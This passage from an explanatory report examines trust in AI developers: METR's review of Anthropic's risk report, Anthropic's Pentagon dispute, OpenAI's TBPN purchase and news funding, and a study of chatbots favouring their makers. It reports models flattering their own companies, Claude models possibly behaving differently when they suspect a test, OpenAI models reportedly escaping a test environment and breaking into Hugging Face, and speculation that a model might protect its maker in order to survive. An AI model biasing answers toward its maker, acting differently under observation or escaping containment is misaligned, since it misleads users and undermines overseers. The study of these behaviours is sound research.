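This mattered for Anthropic's reputation because its public report in August had acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. METR also read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated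 a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but the public version left out the doubt, and the omission suited the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing that the threshold looked to have "already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

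Anthropic's reading has some basis. If progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is roughly 1.8 times, slightly below the threshold. The estimates are too rough to show whether the company was above or below it, which was METR's complaint about the August wording.

Anthropic moved quickly afterwards, telling investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. METR may not deserve the credit for this, because Anthropic had already warned in its previous filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had published a technical document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying it did not consider that this model had met the threshold. Zinner notes that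 both judgements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

The episode counts for and against Anthropic. METR could compare the two versions only because Anthropic handed over the private one, and a company with much to hide would have risked far more by doing so. Yet Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for the same reason and because the details were commercially sensitive.

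His reason is serious, but it would also be a convenient excuse, and readers can't tell which it is without seeing the redacted pages. The company can also withdraw access. METR had access because Anthropic agreed to it, and Anthropic could decline individual requests during the work.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Refusing a contract is the most expensive of these signals, and in 2026 Anthropic paid far more for one refusal than the contract itself.

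Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

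On 3 March Hegseth determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) summarises the appeals court's opinion, which gives this chronology.

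The government had issued two designations under different laws, so the dispute went to two courts. In August a federal district court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other, which was issued under a 2018 law on the security of government procurement. The court ruled two to one that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk.

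In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a post on a conservative legal blog, Eastman (2026) gives the government's central argument, that the Pentagon need not depend on an AI supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations. On this view, a commander can't easily plan around a tool whose maker reserves the right to object. Elected officials and the law already determine what the armed forces may do, and a software company has no mandate to add its own rules. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court majority also accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk in itself.

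All of this could be true even if Anthropic is sincere. The Pentagon sees more risk the more firmly the company means what it says. The department concluded that Anthropic was an unreliable supplier from the same conduct that might persuade a worried citizen that the company keeps its word.

The argument better supports buying from someone else than labeling an American company a security risk. Anthropic made this distinction on 13 October, when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires.

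In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation still stood when he wrote on 20 November.

The refusal does well as a signal on two of the three questions. Outsiders can check it, since the terms are in a published court opinion. Anthropic could have withdrawn it at any time by accepting Hegseth's wording, but it went to court instead and has borne the consequences for months. The third question is harder to judge because it depends on how much Anthropic expected to lose when it refused, and nobody outside the company knows how much of the government's reaction it foresaw.

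The refusal is weaker evidence of safe conduct if it won Anthropic more customers than it lost, because a company that cared only about its image might then have done the same. Anthropic's revenue kept growing fast after the designation, so the dispute did not ruin the business.

The revenue figures don't measure how many customers came or left because of the refusal. Downloads of the Claude app wouldn't measure this any better, because the Super Bowl campaign and a new model had come out only weeks earlier. The best evidence would be a comparison between customers with Pentagon contracts and similar customers without them, but only Anthropic has the data.

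At most, the refusal is evidence about two uses of Claude and some reason to expect that Anthropic will hold to other limits under pressure. It has no bearing on whether the company tests its models properly or remembers to switch on its filters.

### Are the warnings a form of advertising?

Anthropic's public warnings about its own industry might look like another costly signal, since few companies tell the public that their product could do terrible harm. Sam Altman's phrase "fear-based marketing" expresses the opposite view, that such warnings help to sell the product. On this view, the warnings imply that the product is very capable, and a company that worries about the danger in public seems like a good one to buy it from.

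The best evidence for this view is "There's hope in hard questions", a commercial that Anthropic launched in July 2026. *Anthropic Asks Some Hard Questions* (2026), by STALKR, a firm that worked on the commercial, describes it as a 90-second film that aired extensively during the football World Cup.

The Anthropic advertisement opens on a burning house and continues with still photographs. *Найновіша реклама Anthropic лякає людей* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists photographs of a crowd under facial recognition, a homeless man asleep in the street, rows of gravestones and what appear to be miners. Members of the public ask questions over the photographs, such as "Can AI be trusted?" and "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?" The questions change about halfway through.

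Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026), the statement that launched the film, presented the film as part of an effort to listen. The company had surveyed 52,000 Americans and 81,000 Claude users. It asked the public to send in more questions and promised to "publicly track and report" what it did about them, including where it fell short.

Many viewers disliked the film. Altman wrote that he had thought it was satire and had kept checking whether the account was a misspelt imitation of Anthropic's. Landymore (2026) gave the film its darkest reading in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*. Сизов quotes a critic who was appalled that Anthropic had paired the question about brakes with a shot that seemed to come from Arlington National Cemetery, where the United States buries its war dead. Others liked the film, and Nield (2026) quotes both kinds of reaction in his title, *Either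 'profoundly beautiful' or 'dystopian marketing slop'*. These responses came from people who post about commercials, many of whom work in technology, so they are a poor guide to what the World Cup audience thought.

Fast Company's *Advertising isn't the answer to Anthropic's hard questions* objects that the film casts Anthropic as "the good guy of AI". Сизов reports a similar criticism, that the film uses a well-tried technique in which a brand takes responsibility for its industry's harm in order to look best placed to prevent it. This seems right as a description of the film. Any rival could have bought the same airtime for the same message, so the film proves no more than the billboards do. But a company can still believe what it advertises. Settling whether Anthropic means its warnings requires looking at the ones that went against its own interests.

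Some safety positions clearly carry political risk for the company that takes them. Anthropic told investors that its positions on safety could bring political backlash, and by then it was already fighting the Pentagon in court. A company that only wanted to seem powerful could have boasted about its benchmark scores and kept on good terms with the administration.

Other warnings commit companies to less than they seem to. Senior figures from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a statement, reprinted in the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, asking the US government to support tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Both asked for a collective slowdown, and neither obliged the people making the request to do anything in the meantime. About six weeks later, METR assessed that Anthropic itself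 had sped up. Amodei could reply that a company that slows down alone hands the lead to a less careful one. That may be true, but it makes his call for a slowdown weak evidence of Anthropic's own restraint.

A better test is to compare what a company tells the public with what it writes in private. The public version should be more alarming if the warnings are a sales technique, while the two should roughly match if the warnings are sincere. METR's review of the August report allows one such comparison, in which the private version was more alarming. This counts against the idea that Anthropic exaggerates danger to sell its products, at least in its technical reports. It also means that the public got a more reassuring account than the company's own researchers did.

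One comparison is weak evidence. More could come from lawsuits, leaks or Congress. Mowshowitz, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. It would also be informative if a developer delayed a profitable model because of a danger it had warned about, or supported a law that would bind it more tightly than its competitors. A smaller test will be whether Anthropic's promised report on its hard questions lists any shortcomings, which anyone will be able to check.

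## What happens when AI developers own, fund or filter the news?

An AI developer can gain some of the trust that readers place in independent coverage by buying a news outlet, funding one, or building the chatbot that people ask about the news. OpenAI has done all three. xAI owns the social network X and the chatbot Grok. People who depend on such a developer may drop a story without being told to, which makes the developer's influence hard to detect.

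### OpenAI buys a talk show

TBPN (Technology Business Programming Network) is a three-hour talk show that John Coogan and Jordi Hays stream every weekday from Los Angeles. They started it as a weekly podcast in October 2024 and soon had Mark Zuckerberg, Satya Nadella and Sam Altman as guests. They cover executives' job changes the way sports presenters cover player transfers.

On 2 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it had bought the show, and published a message to staff from Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications. Simo wrote that "the standard communications playbook just doesn't apply to us" and that OpenAI had a responsibility to help create a space for constructive conversation about AI. TBPN already had such a space, so OpenAI bought it instead of building its own. According to Palazzolo's *Why OpenAI’s Fidji Simo Bought the TBPN Podcast*, Simo led the purchase after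 several public relations stumbles at the company.

Simo promised that TBPN would keep choosing its guests and making its own editorial decisions, and said the agreement explicitly protected this. In the same message, she told staff that the TBPN team would report to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and that she wanted to use its talent for marketing "outside of the show".

The promise covers what goes on air, but the announcement doesn't specify who sets the budget, who can dismiss the hosts or who would decide whether OpenAI had broken the promise. Coogan and Hays can interview OpenAI's competitors and help OpenAI compete with them on the same day. Neither company disclosed the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI paid the hosts partly in shares, which would give them a financial interest in OpenAI's reputation.

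*The Financial Times* put the price OpenAI paid for TBPN in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. Frankel (2026), in *Why Top Tech Titans Talk to TBPN*, gave a reported range of $100 million to $125 million and said the show had 70,000 regular daily viewers. That is about $1,400 to $1,800 per regular viewer, or about $2,900 if OpenAI paid $200 million. Short versions of the show reach other people, so the cost per person reached is lower.

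TBPN could hardly have earned back its purchase price by selling advertising. The show expected $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025 and aimed for $15 million in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*. Even at $15 million a year with no costs, OpenAI would have needed nearly seven years to recover $100 million. OpenAI chose to wind down the advertising business, so it must expect its return in some other form.

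The most likely one is influence over the people who watch. Lehane described them as developers, builders, entrepreneurs and "thought leaders in AI". They choose which model their company will use, where to work and what to invest in. At its rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spends about $100 million a year on stock for every 120 employees, so TBPN might not have to sway many viewers to be worth its price. Ending the advertising also frees the hosts from pressure by advertisers, but it leaves OpenAI as the only company paying them.

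### The case for and against the purchase

Technology companies have owned media for a century. In *OpenAI isn’t just buying a podcast — it’s buying influence*, Gold and Stelter note that the radio maker RCA created the broadcaster NBC in 1926, partly to sell radios. Lehane gave them other examples, including Microsoft's part in launching the news channel MSNBC. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that nobody minds when one media company buys another, but people assume the worst when the buyer is a technology company. Still, it argues, a rich owner committed to quality can preserve it.

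OpenAI also has a selfish reason to keep its promise. If the show became a three-hour advertisement, engineers and founders would probably stop watching, and OpenAI would have wasted its money. Altman wrote that he didn't expect the hosts "to go any easier on us".

The historical examples are less reassuring than they sound. RCA wanted to sell radios, and any good programme helped with that, even one that criticised RCA. OpenAI wants viewers to think well of AI, and presumably of OpenAI, so an episode that makes either look bad works against that aim.

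Critics mostly doubted that TBPN had any independence worth protecting. Peers, in *Why OpenAI's TBPN Deal is No Joke*, thought OpenAI wanted to use videos to get more people to use AI. Gold and Stelter report that Peers called the promise of independence "irrelevant" because he couldn't imagine TBPN doing a hard-hitting piece on OpenAI in the first place. Mike Isaac, who covers Silicon Valley for *The New York Times*, called the purchase "a marketing expense".

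Coogan more or less agreed with Peers about the show's character. "We were never in the scoop industry," he said on the day of the sale, according to TheWrap's *Why OpenAI Bought Tech Talk Show TBPN*. Hays added that when companies offered them exclusives, he and Coogan suggested giving the news to a newspaper first, then discussing it on the show.

Defector's *Tech Media Propaganda Operation Makes It Official, Goes In House At OpenAI* is harsher, arguing that AI companies see little reason to explain themselves to journalists, whose profession their products threaten to replace. That argument doesn't fit OpenAI very well, since the company has given newsrooms millions of dollars.

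If Peers is right, the public lost no investigative reporting when OpenAI bought TBPN, but it could still lose a show where competitors appear side by side. Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026) predicted that turning the show into one company's "influence arm" would put off at least some guests and viewers. Hays may once have had a similar worry. A writer at The Information recalled asking him the year before whether he and Coogan would take investors' money, and Hays saying he believed "it would destroy us".

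### How TBPN has covered its owner

The show faced an early test on 12 May 2026, when Altman testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of manipulating him into giving tens of millions of dollars to a nonprofit that they then turned into a business. Coogan and Hays spent the first 13 minutes of the show on the trial.

The TBPN hosts covered material that was unflattering to Altman. According to the show's transcript, they told viewers that two former insiders, Mira Murati and Helen Toner, had criticised Altman's candour, and that his co-founder Ilya Sutskever had spent a year compiling a document about Altman's "manipulative behavior". They also read out live posts from the courtroom by Isaac, the reporter who had called TBPN's sale a marketing expense. In one, Isaac wrote that Musk's lawyers had portrayed Altman as "a fundamentally slippery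 operator".

The hosts also helped Altman a little. One said that people who quote Altman's 2015 remark about AI destroying the world always leave out the next sentence, in which he said he was starting an organisation to work on the problem. Much of the rest was jokes about how little Isaac had eaten that day. Nobody mentions in the transcript of the trial segment that OpenAI owns the show, though the video may have carried a notice on screen.

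All the damaging facts were already public, through sworn testimony and other people's reporting. The episode is decent evidence that OpenAI doesn't stop the hosts from repeating bad news, but it doesn't show whether they would look for it themselves.

Later programmes have a similar mix. StationLM's *TBPN* lists episodes from 30 July to 13 August. They include discussions of Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI and of OpenAI models that escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The list also includes "Astra Ends Math", about an OpenAI model's success with open mathematical problems. The tone of the discussions can't be judged from their titles.

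If Semafor's prediction comes true, it would show in the guest list. On 5 February, two months before the sale, Altman and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic appeared in the same episode, according to StationLM's *Sam Altman on Codex 5.3 Launch* (2026). The August list names mostly founders and investors, and no well-known executives of Anthropic, Google or Meta. But it covers only two weeks in midsummer, which is too short a period to show that competitors are staying away.

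A proper test would compare the show's tone and guests for several months before and after the sale, and nobody seems to have published one. The test would also have to account for how friendly the hosts already were to OpenAI. Altman had invested in Coogan's first company and had known him for about 13 years, and in February TBPN had made the parody website about Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials. OpenAI may have bought the show because it was already sympathetic, in which case the comparison would find little change.

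### Elon Musk and X

Jessica Lessin, who founded The Information, summed up the deal by saying that Musk "has X" and Altman now "has TBPN". The comparison understates what Musk has. Anyone can watch a whole episode of TBPN and judge whether it is fair. X carries posts by anyone who signs up, including xAI's critics and competitors, and its owner controls the software that selects which posts other people see. Users don't know which posts they weren't shown, so biased ranking is much harder to spot than a soft interview.

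xAI's chatbot is part of this system. Musk said in October 2025 that Grok reads every post on X in order to recommend content, as Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, note. They also cite a statement by Igor Babuschkin, then head of engineering at xAI, that someone had changed Grok's instructions to block sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Columbia Journalism Review reported in February 2026 that Grok was increasingly both suggesting and approving changes to Grokipedia, Musk's imitation of Wikipedia.

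Musk's control of X also limits what OpenAI gained from buying TBPN. Altman used X to praise the purchase, and the show streams there as well as on YouTube. OpenAI therefore still relies on Musk, who took it to court, to reach part of the show's audience.

Technology interests other than frontier developers also influence the press. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that supports journalism, complains that a newspaper's editorials about data centres often failed to disclose clearly that its owner was Amazon's largest shareholder. It also says Peter Thiel has backed a venture that proposes to score journalists on the "rigor" of their reporting.

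### Grants, licences and lawsuits

OpenAI is the leading corporate supporter of American journalism, according to Richard Tofel's *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026). Tofel used to run the business side of ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, and has consulted for two of the organisations that distribute OpenAI's money. He puts OpenAI's gifts to US newsrooms at $25 million in cash over the last few years, many times what Microsoft or Google has given, and says Anthropic had given nothing.

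This is a lot of money for newsrooms but very little for OpenAI. It is about 38% of what iSpot estimates OpenAI spent on television advertising in 2025 alone, and at most a quarter of the reported price of TBPN. Tofel adds that OpenAI spent roughly as much on one congressional primary in Manhattan as it gave through the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news.

Much of the money goes through intermediaries. In 2023 OpenAI gave $5 million, plus $5 million in credits for its products, to the American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit local news. The project made grants to 31 newsrooms, an average of at most about $160,000 each. OpenAI renewed the deal in July 2026 with another $5 million, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026).

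A Lenfest Institute programme pays newspapers to hire AI specialists. In 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft together gave it $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits, and each newsroom received $500,000 to employ an AI fellow for two years (Axios, *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project*, 2024). In September 2026, OpenAI alone gave another $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits (Abu-Fadel, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*, 2026).

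Tofel thinks OpenAI almost certainly regards its whole grant programme as marketing and public relations, which could increase the use of its products and "perhaps blunt any impulses toward regulation or taxation". Giving grants as credits supports the first motive, because credits get journalists used to OpenAI's tools and cost the company less than their face value. Tofel gives no evidence from inside the company that it also hopes to avoid regulation or taxation.

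In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to pay for Axios newsrooms in four cities, its first publisher deal to include newsroom funding, according to Axios (2025). By August 2026 the three-year deal covered 13 local newsletters. In return, OpenAI can train its models on Axios's free articles, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* explains.

Critics told the magazine that this lets OpenAI repair its reputation while choosing which local news organisations survive. Jim VandeHei, Axios' chief executive, treats the arrangement as an ordinary sale: "If that payment feels like it's a fair transaction price, you say yes."

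The newsletters produce journalism that might not otherwise exist. Robert Sanchez covers two Colorado counties alone for Axios. While reporting on police use of AI, he had ChatGPT draft a public records request, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is funding 13 Axios local newsletters in a three-year deal*. He noticed that three files were missing from the reply, sent a follow-up letter also drafted by ChatGPT, and got the files the same day. So OpenAI's money paid for some scrutiny of AI, though of the police and not of OpenAI.

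Licensing deals give publishers money or services in exchange for the use of their work. When the owner of *The Guardian* signed one in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said that ChatGPT would show users extended summaries of the newspaper's articles, with attribution and links, and that the newspaper's staff would get ChatGPT's business version. By January 2025 OpenAI had deals of various kinds with 19 publishers and news organisations, according to Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025).

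Other publishers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft. By October 2024 the plaintiffs included *The New York Times*, *The Intercept*, the Center for Investigative Reporting and the owner of the *Chicago Tribune*, according to a report in *The Verge* that techyes (2024) reposted. *The Verge*'s parent company had a licensing deal with OpenAI, which gave the publication a reason to be careful.

The licences could help either side in court, because each one removes a possible plaintiff but is also evidence that AI companies will pay for news, which supports a publisher's claim that unpaid copying costs it money. Tofel reminds recipients of OpenAI's money that the company is also their adversary in court, in a fight that may be "existential for newsrooms" but not for OpenAI.

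### Does the money change coverage?

No study seems to have measured whether OpenAI's grants or licences change how recipients write about the company. The available evidence is testimony and a few examples.

Ben Werdmuller directed technology at ProPublica when it took part in the Lenfest programme. In *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding*, Werdmuller (2026) wrote that he never felt he had to abandon the newsroom's very careful approach to AI, and that he was "very far from being an AI fanboy". He no longer works there, so he had less reason to flatter the funder. But he managed software, and any pressure on coverage would have fallen on reporters and editors.

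Axios complained in April 2026, well into its deal with OpenAI, that AI laboratories "don't seem to care that consumers hate them." This is evidence against a crude exchange of money for praise. Small effects would be harder to notice, such as editors not assigning certain stories or follow-ups.

Tofel has seen many editors keep their independence from funders and expects that to continue, but he thinks larger sums bring a greater temptation "not to bite the hand offering it". The temptation may be greatest when a grant is about to expire. He believes Google largely reversed its support for news after it saw too little gratitude and more support for regulation, especially in Canada. If he is right, a newsroom funded by OpenAI has reason to worry about what it publishes even if nobody at the company complains.

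A researcher could test for such effects by comparing newsrooms that received OpenAI's money with similar ones that didn't. The American Journalism Project supports more than 50 organisations, and only 31 received direct grants from OpenAI's first gift. Most of the recipients are local newsrooms that seldom write about OpenAI itself, so the best subject would be data centres, which matter to both local readers and the company. The study could measure how often and how critically each group covered them before and after 2023. Any difference would be hard to attribute to the grants alone, because newsrooms that are keen on AI are probably more likely to ask for the money.

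Tofel proposes that newsrooms name the AI company that paid for any tool or product, not only the intermediary, and spend more on holding AI companies to account. Some of the money for that work may come from donors whose interests are opposed to the AI companies'. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes one such donor, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement.

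### Do chatbots protect their makers?

OpenAI says Americans ask ChatGPT for local news a million times a week, according to The Next Web. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a newspaper's investigation of OpenAI gets an account of it from OpenAI's own product. Finke and Casper tested whether chatbots soften bad news about their developers more than other bad news.

They chose seven companies: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. From each they picked three models, normally the oldest and newest available and one other, for a total of 21. They registered their hypotheses and methods publicly before running the main experiment, so they couldn't choose the analysis that gave the most striking result.

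To find negative stories, the researchers searched two years of *The New York Times* and the most popular links on Hacker News. A Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored each story for relevance, controversy and risk to the company's reputation, and grouped stories about the same event. The researchers then added stories that four experts suggested, and more about the two Chinese companies, which had few. This gave them 206 stories.

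They asked the models about the stories in 25 ways. Some prompts asked for a summary or asked whether the article was accurate. Others asked how it reflected on the chief executive, whether the user should boycott the company, or whether an employee should leave it. Models from the seven companies then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on its language, its content and whether it left out anything damaging, with higher scores for answers more favorable to the company. Each answer's final score was the average of these three.

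A simple comparison of averages would be misleading. xAI's controversies might be worse than Google's, and Grok might be more cheerful than Claude about every company. Finke and Casper therefore fitted this regression:

score = overall average + model + story + judge + prompt + θ × χ + error

The four terms after the overall average account for differences between models, stories, judges and prompts. The term χ is +½ when the story is about the company that made the model and −½ when it isn't. The estimate of θ, which the researchers call partiality, is therefore the extra favourable treatment a company's models give that company, after accounting for the other terms.

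Some invented scores make this easier to follow.

| | Stories about xAI | Other stories |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's models | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Other companies' models | 2.4 | 2.6 |

xAI's models score stories about xAI 0.4 points higher than other stories, while everyone else's score them 0.2 points lower. The difference is 0.6 points. The scale is four points long from end to end, so partiality is 0.6 divided by 4, or 0.15. This is almost exactly what the researchers found for xAI. A value of 1 would mean that a company's models were as kind as possible about their maker and as harsh as possible about everyone else.

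| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval | Points on the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 | 0.14 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 | 0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 | −0.04 |

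The effects for xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI are very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers shuffled the unexplained part of the scores a million times, and the shuffled data never produced an effect as large as the real one for xAI, DeepSeek or Anthropic. They found no effect for Alibaba, Meta or Google, and the intervals are narrow enough to rule out one as large as the estimate for OpenAI.

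In one of the clearest examples, the researchers showed Grok a blog post about how it had consulted Musk's posts on X before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. They then asked how the user should change their dealings with xAI. Grok answered that no changes were needed, and counted xAI's response as a point in the company's favour.

The effect for OpenAI averages about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale, too small for any user to notice in one conversation. It matters because every copy of the model has the same slight tilt. The effect for xAI is four times as large, and someone who gave the same article to several chatbots might notice it.

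### How far the results can be trusted

Finke and Casper ran the same regression on the AI models they used as judges, to check whether any favoured its own maker, and found no such bias for any of the seven companies. They hadn't told the judges which model wrote each answer, so a biased judge would have had to guess.

A high score doesn't prove that an answer was wrong, though. The scoring guide gives 5 to a model that advises against a boycott and 1 to one that recommends it, but advising against a boycott is sensible when the complaint is about slow customer service. Comparing the model with other companies' models addresses much of this problem, but it can't establish which side has the facts right, and a model might be more favorable to its maker because it has more information about the company.

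Some of Anthropic's effect may come from Claude models being more suspicious of bad news about the company. A keyword search suggested that they expressed doubt that the story was genuine in 22% of answers about Anthropic, against 9% of answers about other companies. Models can't recognise events after their training data ends, but adjusting for each model's cutoff date barely changed Anthropic's partiality, from 0.047 to 0.045. Claude seems to apply a higher standard of proof to bad news about Anthropic, which is a familiar form of bias in people.

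Claude was also the only model that sometimes disclosed its conflict of interest. Opus 4.7 told one user to take its analysis "with appropriate skepticism" because Anthropic had made the model, and in another case it gave the same reason for declining to advise on a boycott of Anthropic. These disclosures were rare, and Anthropic's models still favoured Anthropic on average.

A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with an ordinary user, and Claude models mentioned the possibility of a test in at least 23 answers. This complicates the study's most hopeful result, that the newest and most capable model tested was the least partial at each of the four companies with an effect. Developers may be fixing the problem, or newer models may be better at recognising tests. The pattern could also be a coincidence, particularly for OpenAI, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.031 and the much older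 GPT-4o scored 0.032. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 and xAI has released Grok 4.6, so the figures don't describe the models most people use now.

### Why some models favour their makers

Finke and Casper offer three explanations, and their data can't decide between them.

A company may have trained or instructed its models to protect it. The researchers point to Anthropic's published guidelines for Claude, which tell it to be cautious about causing "reputational, legal, political, or financial harms to Anthropic". But the passage is about harm caused by Claude's own actions, and accurately summarising a newspaper article doesn't fit that description well. The change to Grok's instructions about Musk and misinformation is better evidence, because someone at xAI deliberately shielded the company's owner from criticism at least once.

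The bias may also be accidental. A company might train its models on internal documents in which employees speak well of it, or tell a model to consider the company's goal of benefiting humanity, as OpenAI's guidelines do. A model could then treat the company's good reputation as part of that goal.

The explanation that would worry safety researchers most is that a model infers on its own that protecting its maker's reputation is useful, for instance to survive or gain influence. Finke and Casper present no direct evidence for this. An accident of training seems the most likely cause of the small effects at Anthropic and OpenAI, because it requires neither a secret instruction nor a scheming model. xAI's effect is large enough, and its record bad enough, that deliberate design remains a serious possibility.

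Researchers could narrow down the cause by telling Claude that Google made it and repeating the questions. If its answers then became more favourable to Google, the bias would depend on which company the model identifies as its maker. If they still favoured Anthropic, the bias more likely came from what the model learned about Anthropic during training. The developers could also examine the training data, which only they can access.

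Finke and Casper suggest that journalists use models from more than one company, or none, when they work on politically sensitive subjects. Newsrooms that accept OpenAI's grants have a financial reason to use only OpenAI's models, because much of the support comes as free use of its products.

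## How do reporters learn what happens inside AI companies, and what changes afterwards?

Investigative reporters uncover what companies have not disclosed. Those who cover frontier AI developers use leaked documents, interviews with current and former staff, court and regulatory filings, and tests of the products. Commentators may rely on facts that other people uncovered, as TBPN's hosts did when they discussed Sam Altman's day in court.

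### Where the facts come from

A leaked document is hard for a company to dispute, especially if an executive signed it. But the leaker chooses which pages to hand over, and those pages seldom show what happened next. Reporters therefore check documents and interviews against each other.

Insiders have their own reasons to talk. Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, guesses that OpenAI's investors and staff criticised Altman more freely in spring 2026 because the company was losing ground to Anthropic and their shares looked less safe. He calls this speculation, but insiders' financial interests do bias what reporters hear. Reporters probably hear most about companies that are already struggling, and learn later about problems at badly run companies whose shares are rising.

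Lawsuits bring out documents that nobody would have leaked, because a court can compel a company to produce them. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, which a jury heard in spring 2026, yielded emails, diary entries and embarrassing text messages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, reposted an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board in October 2022. Altman wanted to release a model that people could run on their own computers before a competitor released one. One advantage, he wrote, was that this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Without the email, outsiders might have taken such a release for generosity. Court evidence is also biased, because lawyers select it to win a case, and Musk runs a competitor.

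Companies also file papers with regulators and tax authorities, who can punish false statements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* reports that *The New Yorker* noticed OpenAI's tax form no longer mentions safety among its most significant activities. Some investigators mostly gather material from existing sources. Nolan (2025) describes "The OpenAI Files", which two nonprofit watchdogs compiled from legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts.

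Reporters can test a product without help from an insider. Finke and Casper needed only access to the chatbots for their study of bias, and a newspaper could run a smaller version with a few subscriptions. A test can show how a chatbot behaves, but not whether anyone at the company knew about that behavior or intended it.

### What keeps insiders quiet

Most technology companies make staff sign confidentiality agreements, which forbid them to reveal internal information. In a non-disparagement agreement, the signer, usually a departing employee, promises not to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts.

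Equity can make these agreements much more powerful. AI companies pay staff partly in equity, which vests, or becomes the employee's own, after a period of work. Someone who believes they could lose vested equity worth millions of dollars has a strong reason to keep quiet, whether or not a court would uphold the threat. Current employees also risk their jobs. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, but that account is disputed.

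Reporters also risk losing access, because companies decide whom to let in. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* describes the book's author, Karen Hao, as one of the few journalists to have gained access to OpenAI. A reporter who hopes for a second interview may be less critical in the first article. Some publishers have business ties to AI companies too. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, David Remnick, the editor of *The New Yorker*, told listeners that the magazine's owner, Condé Nast, has a deal with OpenAI. The magazine had just published a very long and critical investigation of Altman, which the deal evidently didn't prevent.

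### What the law protects

As of late 2026, American law gives employees of AI companies patchy protection when they report problems to the authorities and very little when they talk to the press.

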